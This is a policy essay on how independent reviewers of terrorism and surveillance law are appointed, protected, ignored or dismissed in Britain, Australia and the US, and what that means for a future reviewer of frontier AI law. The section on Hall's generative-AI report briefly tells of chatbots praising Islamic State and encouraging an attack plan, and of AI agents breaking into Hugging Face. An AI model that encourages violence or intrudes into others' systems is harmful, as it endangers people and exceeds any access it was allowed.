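Open competition makes it harder for a minister to appoint a friend. It does less to protect a reviewer already in the job, because ministers alone decide on reappointment. Section 36 does not require a competition, set a maximum term or specify grounds for dismissal, so a government that disliked its reviewer could change the rules without amending the act that created the office.

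The Monitor has more protection. The Governor-General can end the appointment for misbehaviour or incapacity, and must end it in some cases, including bankruptcy, an undisclosed conflict of interest and two weeks' absence without leave in a year. The grounds do not include publishing an embarrassing report. An independent tribunal sets the Monitor's pay, whereas section 36 leaves the British reviewer's allowances to the Home Secretary. The December 2025 amendments added that the Monitor has complete discretion and takes directions from nobody, subject to the Monitor's own act and other laws. They also made the Monitor an official of the Attorney-General's Department for the purposes of financial law. This is probably only an administrative measure, but it is odd alongside a provision declaring the Monitor independent.

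The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has the strongest protection against dismissal: the Prime Minister generally cannot remove the commissioner unless both Houses of Parliament agree. This protection matters more than the length of the term. Members of the American board serve six years, longer than one presidential term, but the board's statute has no rule on dismissal, and the White House removed three members in January 2025.

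A vacancy can also make an office ineffective. Australia's act now requires the government to fill a vacancy as soon as practicable, but again sets no deadline in days. None of the five acts provides for a long, non-renewable term.

The Australian act covers conflicts of interest in less detail. The Monitor must disclose them to the Attorney-General and needs the Attorney-General's written consent for paid work that might conflict with the job. The act does not ban the Monitor from later working for a body they have reviewed. That gap would matter more with AI companies than it does with police forces.

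### Who decides what the public reads

The Australian Monitor decides what to take out of a report, and also prepares a declassified version if the report contains secret information. The grounds for removing material include harm to national security or foreign relations, danger to a person's safety, and cabinet secrets. The Monitor may consult ministers about whether a passage falls under one of these grounds, but the act gives ministers no power to cut it themselves.

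Ministers could still do damage by delaying publication, so the deadline matters. The older version of the act gave the Attorney-General 15 sitting days to put an annual report before Parliament. Parliament does not sit for much of the year, so that period can last for months if it starts just before a long recess. The December 2025 amendments added a limit of 30 ordinary days for reports on individual laws, and whichever limit comes first applies. INSLM's *Annual Reports*, on the Monitor's website, gives the same limit for the annual report.

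In Britain the minister must lay a copy of the reviewer's report before Parliament, and section 36 contains no power to remove passages first. The reviewer therefore has to write a report that is fit to publish, and officials then check it for secrets. But the minister can hold the report back until satisfied that it will not prejudice criminal proceedings, which can mean a long delay if a terrorism trial is pending. Anderson found that the government published his reports within three weeks of receiving them, although he once had to remind it of its promise to be prompt.

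The Investigatory Powers Act is a worse model for AI on this point. The Prime Minister can leave out parts of the Commissioner's annual report after consulting the Commissioner, and must tell Parliament that something is missing. One permitted ground is prejudice to the country's economic well-being. A minister trying to persuade a developer to build a research centre in Britain might think this ground covered most criticism of the developer's models.

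None of the five acts places a general duty on the government to answer a reviewer's recommendations. Blackbourn (2017) found that two successive Australian governments gave no response to the first Monitor's 82 recommendations. The Australian government has since answered some later reports, though a future government could stop doing so. The Attorney-General's Department's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor* lists the responses, which ministers put before Parliament. In Britain, the Treasury answered Anderson's reports within weeks, while the Home Office took about nine months to send a nine-page reply to a 140-page report of June 2012. A statutory deadline would have brought that reply sooner but would not have improved its quality.

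### Companies and trade secrets

These offices exist mainly to oversee the state, so there is much less law on companies than on government files. An AI reviewer would need the most new legislation on companies.

The Canadian agency has an impressive right of access, but only to information held by federal departments. A British reviewer with the same right could read everything a developer had given AISI, but nothing the developer had not shared. The British terrorism reviewer has no power over companies under section 36 either.

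The American board can compel private companies to hand over evidence only by asking the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General has 30 days to agree or explain why not, and must tell Congress about a refusal. A court can enforce the subpoena if the company ignores it, but a member of the President's cabinet decides whether to issue it. Under a similar rule, an AI reviewer who wanted documents from a company that ministers were trying to attract would depend on a government that had a reason to refuse.

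The most direct precedent is the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Telecoms and postal operators that may have to help with surveillance must give the Commissioner any documents and information needed for the job. They must also provide technical help, including access to their systems, which is close to what an AI reviewer would want from a developer. But the Commissioner wants to know how the state uses its powers through these companies, which a phone company has little reason to hide. A developer would have much more to lose by answering questions about its own safety tests.

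The Australian Monitor's powers apply to any "person", a word that in Australian federal law normally includes a company. According to Defence Connect's *Intelligence committee publishes trust but verify report*, the then Monitor, James Renwick, reviewed a law that lets police and intelligence agencies require communications providers to help them. Renwick concluded that, with two exceptions, the law was or was likely to be necessary, but that it would protect rights properly only if Parliament adopted his central recommendations. So one person with legal training can review a statute that places technical duties on private companies. Those companies had reason to cooperate, though, because the law under review let the state give them orders.

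Used against an uncooperative AI developer, the Australian act would have several weaknesses:

- A court cannot imprison a company. It can usually fine one up to five times as much as an individual, which here comes to around A$50,000, far less than a leading developer might pay to keep a damaging test result private.
- A person may refuse to answer if the answer might expose them to a penalty. A frontier AI law would probably penalise developers for failing to report incidents, and unreported incidents are exactly what the reviewer would be asking about.
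- The protection for people who hand over secrets covers prohibitions made by or under legislation. It does not mention confidentiality agreements, which many people who leave technology companies have signed. A court might decide that a lawful demand overrides a contract anyway, but an engineer without a lawyer could not be sure of that.
- The rules on storing and returning sensitive documents apply to papers from government agencies. A developer would want at least as much protection for its files, and would have a fair point if the reviewer's office had worse security than its own.

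Under the act, trade secrets are not among the Monitor's grounds for leaving something out of a published report. A developer that handed over details of how it trains a model would therefore have no assurance, in this act at least, that they would stay unpublished. Developers would probably fight every request as a result.

A ground for withholding anything a developer considers commercially sensitive would be worse, because almost any unfavourable test result could hurt sales. A sensible rule would probably protect only technical details a competitor could copy, but not the fact that a model failed a test or that the company knew. The reviewer would decide what the rule protected, and a developer that disagreed would have a few days to go to court.

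The British terrorism reviewer is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a company could not use the Act to request a rival's documents from the reviewer's office. Giving an AI reviewer the same exemption would reassure developers, but it would also make the reviewer's dealings with them harder to examine. Because the office would be at such risk of capture, it should at least have to publish a list of its meetings with developers.

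## A long case history: the UK reviewer of terrorism law

Britain has had some form of independent review of its terrorism laws for almost fifty years. That is long enough to compare the theory of the office with its record, but reviewers wrote much of that record themselves. Anderson gives the fullest account and is candid about failures, but he was describing his own job. Some of the academics who know the office best have also worked with it. Clive Walker, a leading scholar of terrorism law, has advised both Anderson and a later reviewer, Jonathan Hall, and Anderson thanks Walker and Jessie Blackbourn for help with his article. Evidence from courts, ministers and critics therefore deserves extra weight.

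### From one report to a permanent post

On 21 November 1974, bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism Act. It banned the IRA, gave the police wide powers to arrest suspects and check travellers, and allowed exclusion orders, which usually confined a person to Northern Ireland. The powers would lapse unless Parliament renewed them, at first every six months and later every year.

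In 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, told MPs that people who worried about civil liberties but did not support the IRA needed independent reassurance. That December the government asked Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how the terrorism law was working. His terms of reference required him to accept that the law was still needed, so he could not conclude that Britain would be better off without it.

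Shackleton's report of August 1978 found some of the powers much more valuable than others. Ministers cut the maximum detention under the port powers to seven days, agreed to review exclusion orders after three years and began to publish quarterly statistics, which later reviewers depended on. They would not drop the offence of withholding information about terrorism, and similar offences still exist. Lord Jellicoe, a Conservative, made more than 50 recommendations in 1983. Most added safeguards, but he also wanted to extend the arrest and port powers to international terrorism. So almost from the beginning, reviewers have proposed expanding the state's powers as well as limiting them.

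The government introduced annual review in 1984 as a milder alternative to a commission of inquiry. According to researchers at the University of Birmingham, Lord Elton offered it to prevent an amendment that would have written the commission into the new act. Annual review had no statutory basis until 2000.

The early annual reviewers used the same access very differently. Viscount Colville recommended in 1987 that exclusion orders should lapse. About ten years later a new Home Secretary leaned towards that view, but John Rowe, by then the reviewer, argued for keeping the orders. Writing in the *Guardian* in 1994, the legal scholar Conor Gearty called Colville "a persistent nuisance to the Executive over many years" and Rowe uncritical. Anderson is kinder to Rowe, and points out that it took integrity to defend the orders when the minister no longer favoured them. Either way, ministers who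 choose the reviewer have a good deal of influence over how critical the reports will be.

The Terrorism Act 2000 made the main powers permanent and required annual review by law. Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006 now sets out that requirement. Since 2015, the reviewer has had to report annually only on the 2000 act and can choose which other terrorism laws to examine. The Birmingham researchers still found the arrangements fragmented.

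Five people have held the post since 2001. The government approached Lord Carlile, a former Liberal Democrat MP, hours before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He served for more than nine years, and Anderson took over in February 2011. Max Hill followed in 2017 but left the next year to become Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the service that prosecutes terrorism cases. The post was then vacant for more than six months until Hall started in May 2019. Rupert Jones, a former judge, replaced Hall on 23 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026).

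### Secret evidence in the civil courts

In October 2011 the government proposed closed hearings for civil cases involving national security. If someone sued an intelligence agency, for example, the judge could read secret evidence that the claimant and their lawyers could not see. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate would act for the claimant in the closed part of the case, but could not take instructions from the claimant once that part had begun.

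Ministers said that courts could not try some cases fairly without the plan, and that the United States had become nervous about sharing intelligence because British judges had claimed the power to disclose it. Outsiders could not check either claim. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Anderson to give evidence on the plan in January 2012, although the subject fell outside his statutory duties.

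Officials briefed Anderson on the first claim but left some of his questions unanswered. He told the committee publicly that he did not know whether officials were just being too cautious or whether the government lacked the evidence. The government then gave him full access to seven cases, apparently in response to his comments. He read all the secret material and discussed it with the departments and agencies involved and their barristers. He cautiously concluded that closed hearings should be available for a small number of cases, though he could not say how small.

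Anderson questioned British agencies and prosecutors to test the claim about American nervousness. Sceptical campaigners and parliamentarians wanted more, so he went to Washington and spoke to senior lawyers and officials at the White House, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. He reported that the nervousness was real. The committee questioned him closely and accepted this finding, though it was more critical of his conclusion about the seven cases.

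Anderson had largely supported the government on the secret questions, but he thought its bill went too far. He wanted the judge, rather than either side, to decide whether a case needed a closed hearing. He also thought the government's opponents would sometimes want a closed hearing and should be able to ask for one. The committee agreed, and the Opposition supported amendments. After some government defeats and concessions, the amendments became part of the Justice and Security Act 2013.

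In the debates on the bill, 14 MPs and 17 peers referred to Anderson's evidence 87 times, and about half of these references were to his conclusions on classified matters. The count mostly measures how useful politicians found him. In January 2014, nine speakers in a single debate, including the Home Secretary and her Labour shadow, cited another of his reports to support various arguments. Anderson complains that politicians cite the reviewer's reports selectively in heated debates.

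Better evidence comes from Lord Wallace, one of the ministers responsible for the bill, who told the Lords that Anderson had helped persuade the government to change its position on a number of issues. Ministers have little reason to credit someone else when they back down. The point about judges did not depend on secret files, though, and Anderson says much of his argument came from practising lawyers and academics. His access probably made MPs more willing to listen to it.

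The episode is the best documented example of a reviewer obtaining files by complaining in public. The threat worked partly because the government wanted Parliament to pass a controversial bill and needed somebody credible to confirm its claims. The seven cases are weaker evidence if the government's lawyers chose them, because the lawyers probably chose the ones that best supported the bill.

### Police powers at ports

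Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000 lets the police question travellers at ports and airports to find out whether they are terrorists. Officers do not need to suspect anything, and a traveller who refuses to answer commits an offence. When Anderson became reviewer, the police could hold someone for up to nine hours.

Anderson was struck by how broad the power was and how much ill feeling it could cause. In his 2011 and 2012 reports, he called for a full public consultation. The main pressure for reform then came from Muslim groups and from Liberty, a civil liberties organisation that was backing a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. The Home Secretary eventually agreed to consult, but only on six proposed changes, one of which would cut the maximum detention to six hours. None dealt with the issues Anderson considered most important: stops without suspicion, compulsory answers,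 interviews that started before a solicitor arrived, and the police's claimed right to copy and keep the contents of a traveller's phone.

Anderson made one further gain. His reports had first publicised the copying of phones, and after he raised it again in July 2013, the government added an amendment to its bill. But the press and Parliament paid little attention to the rest.

In mid-August 2013 the police used Schedule 7 to stop David Miranda, the partner of a *Guardian* journalist, at Heathrow. They thought he might be carrying secret files that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made recommendations on all the major issues, the Home Affairs Committee widened an inquiry to include Schedule 7, and members of Parliament tabled new amendments.

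The courts added to the pressure. The Strasbourg court had agreed in May to hear the case that Liberty was backing. In October the UK Supreme Court criticised the power, and in November the High Court ruled that a traveller held at a port could have a solicitor present at the interview. The police changed their practice and the government amended its bill again.

Anderson had been right about the problems two years before most politicians took an interest, but his reports alone led only to a narrow consultation and an amendment on phones. The larger response required a scandal and a series of court cases. His reports still helped, because everyone in the main cases relied on them and every judgment cites them. A reviewer may be most useful for having already collected the evidence when a scandal makes people want it.

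In one respect Anderson asked for less than the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wanted the police to meet a higher standard of suspicion before using the more intrusive port powers. Anderson suggests that the time he had spent watching officers at work might explain the difference. He may have understood the job better than the MPs and peers did, or he may have come to see it as the officers did. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and Anderson may not have been able to either.

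The power to stop people without suspicion remained. In *Beghal v United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that Schedule 7, as it stood before the 2014 reforms, violated the right to private life. The judges noted that ministers had not adopted important recommendations from the reviewer, and held that the reviewer's oversight could not make up for the lack of other safeguards.

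The police now use the power much less. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) reports 2,737 examinations of people in 2023, down about 95% from 60,127 in 2012. Police told Hall that they had reduced examinations through better targeting. Criticism from reviewers and judges might also have contributed, but the figures cannot show how much.

Hall had a clearer success when he reviewed a single misuse of the power. In April 2023 counter-terrorism police stopped Ernest Moret, a French citizen, at St Pancras station in London. Hall published a special report on the stop within about three months. He concluded that the police had been investigating a public order matter, and that Parliament never intended Schedule 7 to be used for that purpose. The government agreed to state this limit in the code that officers follow.

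### The veil, and Lord Carlile's record

The 2011 ruling that Anderson cites as an example of review acting as a veil also concerned Schedule 7. A traveller had asked the High Court for permission to challenge the use of the power. Mr Justice Collins accepted that the man felt wrongly and unfairly treated, but refused permission. He said that Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed that the power was effective and necessary, and he thought the opposite "not arguable".

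Within three years Parliament had shortened the permitted detention and the High Court had strengthened the right to a solicitor, so much about the power was open to dispute. Carlile's reports were evidence that the police needed a power of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it had enough safeguards or that officers had treated this traveller fairly.

Courts have also used reviewers' reports against the government. More than 30 cases between 2003 and early 2014 referred to them. In 2013 the Supreme Court thought Anderson's concerns about the legal definition of terrorism deserved serious consideration. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights relied extensively on Carlile when it ruled against section 44, a power to stop and search people in the street without suspicion. The police had used section 44 more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. Carlile had told them they were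 using it too much, but they cut back too late to save the power.

Carlile gave qualified support to two other measures that failed, so his support was not a reliable sign that a measure would survive challenge. One was the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain could not deport. The House of Lords, then the highest court, declared it incompatible with human rights in 2004. The other was Tony Blair's proposal to let the police question suspects for up to 90 days before charging them, which Parliament defeated.

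But Carlile could also restrain the government. Control orders let ministers place severe restrictions on suspects who had not been convicted. Carlile had read the secret files and knew how dangerous some of these people might be, yet he recommended that no order last more than two years. The government adopted the limit in late 2011, when it replaced control orders with milder restrictions called TPIMs. Anderson considers the limit the most significant of the liberal changes made then.

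In early 2014 the limit freed two men from all restrictions, even though the Home Secretary and the High Court believed they had plotted to blow up several transatlantic airliners. The limit did not last either. Hall explains that ministers can keep a TPIM made since June 2021 in force for up to five years. A later government facing different pressures can therefore undo a reform that a reviewer has won.

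Anderson attributes the liberal reforms of 2010 to 2012 mainly to the manifestos of the two coalition parties, with some help from Strasbourg, rather than to reviewers. His own experience with TPIMs was similar. In March 2014 he recommended several changes, including tighter limits on where suspects could live and travel, and a higher standard of proof for imposing restrictions. The government accepted them in a bill that November, but Anderson acknowledges in *The Independent Review of UK Terrorism Law* that it did so only after the official threat level had risen and people were demanding action on fighters returning from Syria. Ministers were readier to act on the reviewer's advice when events had given them their own reasons to do so.

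They were also slow to answer. The Home Office took nine months to respond to the June 2012 report. In November 2016, Anderson wrote on the reviewer's website that the government had taken 14 months to reply to his September 2015 report, and he called the reply "a mixed bag".

### The 2015 review of surveillance powers

Anderson probably had his greatest influence through a review outside his annual duties. In 2014 Parliament passed an emergency law on retaining communications data. All the main parties agreed to include a requirement that the reviewer advise the next government on what surveillance powers and safeguards the country needed.

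The result was *A Question of Trust*, which Anderson published in June 2015 with more than 120 recommendations. He wanted one clear law to replace a confusing collection of older ones, and one oversight body to replace several commissioners. He also wanted judges to authorise interception warrants, which ministers had always done. But he was willing to let the intelligence agencies keep their powers to collect data in bulk, under strict safeguards.

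The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 followed much of this plan. It brought most of the powers into one statute and created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The government compromised on warrants, leaving the decision with ministers but giving judges a veto. The Act also kept the bulk powers.

The Opposition wanted a further check on those powers while the bill was in Parliament. Anderson carried it out with a small team of security-cleared specialists and reported in August 2016. He found a proven operational case for three of the four bulk powers, and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, large-scale hacking. His only recommendation was a panel of technical advisers, which the government wrote into the act.

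Anderson was only partly responsible for the new law. Snowden's leaks had made surveillance a major public issue, and two other inquiries in 2015 also called for a new statute. The emergency law was due to expire at the end of 2016, so ministers had to bring in a replacement. These were nearly ideal conditions for a reviewer, who usually comments on laws that ministers would prefer to leave alone. A frontier AI law should therefore probably have an expiry date, with the reviewer's report due a few months before it.

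### Jonathan Hall's record

Several of Hall's ideas became law or reached a government bill. After released prisoners carried out attacks in 2019 and 2020, he recommended new police powers to arrest and search terrorist offenders on release, and Parliament created those powers. Mahmood (2025), in *Response to the 2023 annual report*, says Hall's work led to a new court order to steer people aged 21 and under away from terrorism. The Home Office also credits him with the idea for a power to designate organisations that carry out hostile acts for foreign states.

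After a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, some people wanted a broader definition of terrorism. Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, advised against this and suggested a separate offence of planning a mass killing without a terrorist motive. Hall (2026) reports in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that the government accepted both pieces of advice. He also warns there that exceptional counter-terrorism measures are spreading into ordinary criminal law, and admits that his own proposed offence is an example.

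Most of these ideas gave the state more power. Hall had less success when he asked the government to limit its powers. It rejected his requests to stop imposing TPIMs until it could guarantee legal aid for the people affected, and to end the use of Schedule 7 at the Northern Ireland land border. Although it accepted the restriction that followed the Moret case, the examples mostly fit the explanation that ministers prefer advice that makes their job easier.

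Hall worked closely with the people he reviewed. He attended almost every meeting of the official group that recommends which organisations to ban, and was impressed by the quality of its debates. The group may do its job well, or long contact with it may have made Hall less critical. He knew he risked becoming "institutionalised", and answered questions from journalists and radio callers partly to guard against it.

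Some critics doubt that this was enough. In *The UK's Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos*, the journalist Owen Jones (2026) questions Hall's impartiality, especially on Palestine. He objects that Hall called for a ban on pro-Palestinian demonstrations and defended the ban on the group Palestine Action. The article is openly hostile, and Hall's strong opinions do not show that the Home Office had captured him. Hall had also written that the government was right to resist calls to extend terrorism law to more protest activity after the Hamas attack of October 2023. But a reviewer who publicly takes sides on a divisive issue will find it harder to convince the other side that a law is working.

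### Hall on generative AI

Hall first raised the subject in a newspaper article, after posing as a member of the public to test chatbots. One praised Islamic State freely, as Silicon UK's *Terrorism Tsar Warns Of AI Chatbot Radicalisation Risk* reports, but because the speaker was a machine, nobody had committed a crime. Hall then made AI the theme of his annual report of July 2025. Kye Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, thought that without this theme the report would have interested few people outside the security world.

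The report examines whether existing law covers seven ways generative AI might help terrorists, from translating propaganda to planning attacks. The law generally covers attack planning well. A person who asks a chatbot how to carry out an attack, and intends to do it, commits the same offence as someone who prepares in any other way. Anyone who builds a model to give terrorists instructions is probably committing an offence too.

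Radicalisation by chatbot is harder to prosecute. Suppose a lonely man spends his evenings talking to a chatbot that praises terrorist attacks. The chatbot cannot commit an offence because it is not a person. The man does not commit an offence by encouraging the chatbot, because the law prohibits encouraging people. The chatbot's creator could not predict exactly what it would say, and cannot be guilty of assisting the man's crime if the man has not committed one. The conversation can therefore be legal unless the man starts to prepare an attack or acquires instructions for one.

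Hall knew of only one real case that came close. Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and had discussed the plan with a chatbot "girlfriend" that encouraged him. Hall concluded there was little evidence of an existing problem that required new laws. But he remembered how slowly Parliament had reacted to the internet, and thought it might be worth acting early.

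Hall's starting point was the law on hacking tools, which makes it a crime to create or supply one for criminal use even if nobody ever uses it. He thought that copying this law directly, with an offence based on intention, might catch the developer of any popular model, who could be virtually certain that at least one of millions of users would produce terrorist material with it. An offence limited to programs designed for terrorism would avoid this, but he thought prosecutors would struggle to prove that a program was designed to produce the narrow range of material that terrorism law prohibits. He therefore suggested an offence of making a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

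Hall's proposal was aimed at people who deliberately build malicious chatbots, so it would do little about frontier AI developers. He thought that a company which released a general-purpose model with inadequate safeguards was too remote from any eventual attack to be liable under terrorism law.

Hall's usual advantage of access to secrets seems to have made little difference here. He describes himself as technically ignorant, and drew on published research, workshops and his own conversations with chatbots. He notes that most technology companies have little reason to reveal how their models work. Without their help, he could still analyse the law expertly but not check what the companies knew about their own products.

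Mahmood, the Home Secretary, replied for the government in December 2025. She accepted that terrorism law was difficult to apply to developers and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in "wider AI legislative plans", but her letter named no bill and gave no date. Hall's next report, in April 2026, lists the recommendation as accepted. That is strictly correct, because he had only asked the government to consider legislating, but there is still no AI bill.

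The delays matter more for AI than for most of Hall's subjects. He normally delivers a draft to the Home Secretary in November for publication early the next year, but this report did not appear until July, and the reply took another five months. Hall left AI agents out of his analysis and mentioned doubts about whether generative AI would be much use for writing cyberattack code, but a year after he published the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

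## Case histories of reviewers who were ignored, delayed or removed

British ministers have often been slow to answer the terrorism reviewer, but they do not appear to have dismissed one. Governments have treated other watchdogs more harshly. An Australian government tried to abolish its Monitor's office after two governments had failed to answer the Monitor's reports. A US president dismissed most of a privacy board. A British Home Secretary dismissed the borders inspector when the department had still not published 15 of the inspector's reports.

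We can use these cases to find weak points in the law, but not to estimate how often such offices fail. The cases are well known because they went badly, and newspapers rarely report that a minister published a review on time. The sample probably also misses the quietest failures, such as a reviewer softening a report in the hope of reappointment, because they leave nothing for a journalist to find. Well-known cases may therefore make failure look more or less common than it is.

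### Australia: no reply, then no Monitor

Bret Walker, a barrister, became Australia's first Monitor in April 2011. Walker's second annual report, submitted in December 2012, covered some of the strongest powers in Australian law. Walker wanted Parliament to repeal control orders in their existing form. Walker also opposed preventative detention orders, which let police hold a person without charge to stop an attack, and the domestic intelligence agency's warrants to detain people for questioning.

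The Prime Minister released the report in May 2013, on the day of the federal budget, as Anderson notes, when Australian journalists were likely to pay little attention to anything else. The timing may not have been deliberate. Parliament was in its summer recess when Walker submitted the report, so the limit of 15 sitting days probably ran out months later. But a rule that lets a government wait five months and then publish on budget day is bad, whatever the government's motives.

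In the next annual report, dated 7 November 2013, Walker complained that there had been "no apparent response" to the previous year's 21 recommendations. A general election that September had brought in a new government under Tony Abbott. The old and new governments could each regard the recommendations as the other's responsibility, and neither broke the law by not responding.

In March 2014 the Abbott government introduced a bill to abolish the office of the Monitor. Ministers presented it as part of a campaign to cut red tape and argued that other bodies already oversaw national security. Walker's term as Monitor ended on 20 April, and the government left the post vacant. It dropped the bill in July, when Australians were travelling to fight for Islamic State and ministers were preparing new terrorism laws. It did not name the next Monitor, Roger Gyles, until December.

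Parliament passed two major security acts while the post was empty. One made it an offence to disclose information about a "special intelligence operation", and this could apply to journalists. The other extended the life of control orders, which Walker had wanted to repeal, and gave ministers the power to suspend passports, which he had recommended. Jonathan Hall had a similar experience in Britain, where the government was more willing to accept new powers than new limits.

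The vacancy did more damage than the bill to abolish the office. The government could leave the post empty by doing nothing, but abolition required a majority in both houses, which took long enough for the government to change its mind in response to events.

The office recovered. In February 2016 Gyles reported on how the new disclosure offence affected journalists, and Parliament later amended the offence to treat outsiders less harshly than intelligence officers. Parliament also adopted his proposal for special advocates in control order cases. In September 2019 the next Monitor, James Renwick, criticised a law under which dual nationals could automatically lose their Australian citizenship for terrorist conduct. A year later Parliament replaced it with a law that let a minister decide whether to remove citizenship.

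The parties that had tried to abolish the office were in power throughout these years, so a change of government does not explain the improvement. One likely reason is that ministers had asked for the reviews of the disclosure offence and the citizenship law, which made the answers harder to ignore. Another is that Gyles and Renwick mostly proposed ways to repair powers, while Walker had proposed abolishing several. Similarly, if a reviewer of frontier AI law recommended clarifying an incident-reporting duty, that would probably get a quicker response than a finding that the whole licensing system was useless, even if the finding mattered more.

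The post still fell vacant between Monitors, for about three months after Gyles left in October 2016 and for at least four after Renwick left in June 2020. Blight promptly replaced Grant Donaldson in November 2023 and was still in office in May 2026. The 30-day limit on publication now makes another budget-day delay unlawful, but a government could still ignore every recommendation.

### United States: a board without a quorum

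The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three of its five members for a quorum, and its seats had been hard to fill long before 2025. Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency in 2007, but it had no members from 2008 until 2012 and lacked a quorum again from early 2017 until October 2018. These gaps arose because presidents were slow to nominate members and the Senate was slow to confirm them, not because anyone was dismissed.

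On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. Trump had nominated two of them, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, in 2018. Neither resigned, and the White House dismissed them, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a record of the lawsuit that followed. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had only days left in her term. She did not join the suit, MeriTalk reports.

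All three were Democrats. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board Discusses What He Considers at Stake* explains that their removal left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams. The stakes it describes include transfers of personal data from Europe, because the European Commission had relied partly on the board's oversight when it decided that American privacy protections were adequate. Outsiders may come to depend on a reviewer in ways that a government does not have to consider when it dismisses the reviewer.

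The campaign group EPIC (2025) and more than two dozen other organisations protested on 3 February that the White House had given no grounds for the dismissals. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their complaint that the only purpose was to deny the board a quorum and so keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The government answered in court that the President did not need a reason. No court has found that the dismissals had the purpose the two members alleged.

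The statute did not mention dismissal, and the case depended on how to interpret that omission. LeBlanc and Felten pointed out that Congress had introduced staggered terms and deleted earlier wording under which members served at the President's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). They thought Congress would hardly have removed those words if it wanted to keep the rule. The Justice Department replied that Congress had rewritten much of the statute in 2007 and would not plausibly have meant to restrict dismissals without saying so clearly, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

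Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the members on 21 May 2025. In a 71-page opinion, he accepted that the act contained no express limit on dismissal but found one implied by the board's structure and purpose. A board whose members the President could dismiss for an unwelcome report would struggle to do the job Congress had given it. Walton ordered the board to treat both members as if they had never left. Together with Williams, they gave the board three members, enough for a quorum.

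The order lasted less than six weeks. On 1 July three appeal judges suspended it while the government appealed. Their reasoning is set out in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and it should worry anyone designing a similar office:

- Board members report to nobody except the President. That makes them "principal officers", a constitutional category whose members the President can normally dismiss at will. Their independence from every other official therefore counted against them.
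- Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit this power, and the board's statute had none.
- Courts had occasionally read a limit into a silent statute, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does. The board analyses what the government does and advises the President and Congress.
- The judges did not accept the loss of the quorum as a reason to keep the members in place. The Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about two other agencies and had still let the dismissals stand for the time being.

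On 18 July, the full appeals court refused to reconsider the suspension. In August, 20 states and the Arizona legislature filed a brief supporting the government. On 1 October, the court took the appeal off its calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

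That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Trump had lawfully dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause in March 2025. The FTC enforces competition and consumer law, and its statute did expressly limit dismissals. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the ruling as the end of a 91-year-old precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed Congress to protect members of some expert commissions from dismissal without cause.

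In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and protected its independence, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). An AI office probably would not get the same protection. In a May 2025 order, the justices had already set the Federal Reserve apart because of its unusual structure and long history, and a new office would have no such history.

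The Supreme Court has shown little interest in other exceptions. The day after *Slaughter*, it refused to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. In October it also declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. Both dismissals stand, though the Court's refusals to hear the cases do not settle the law.

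The privacy board's own case was still open in mid-November 2026. On 13 November, James (2026) urged the appeals court to rule for the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, a panel of the court considered dismissals at two little-known boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The privacy board was probably one of them.

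The litigation has lasted so long that, whoever wins, the President would have to appoint a new member before the board could work again. Felten's term formally expired in January 2025, and the law allowed Felten to stay for one more year at most. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if LeBlanc returned and Williams were still there, the board would be one member short of a quorum.

### An independent AI office after *Slaughter*

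If Congress created a reviewer of frontier AI law inside the executive branch and the statute did not mention dismissal, the President could almost certainly remove that person at any time. It is less clear whether the President could do so if the statute limited dismissal. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* summarises *Slaughter* as covering multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. Unlike the FTC, which can take a company to court, a reviewer who only reads files and publishes reports arguably exercises no executive power.

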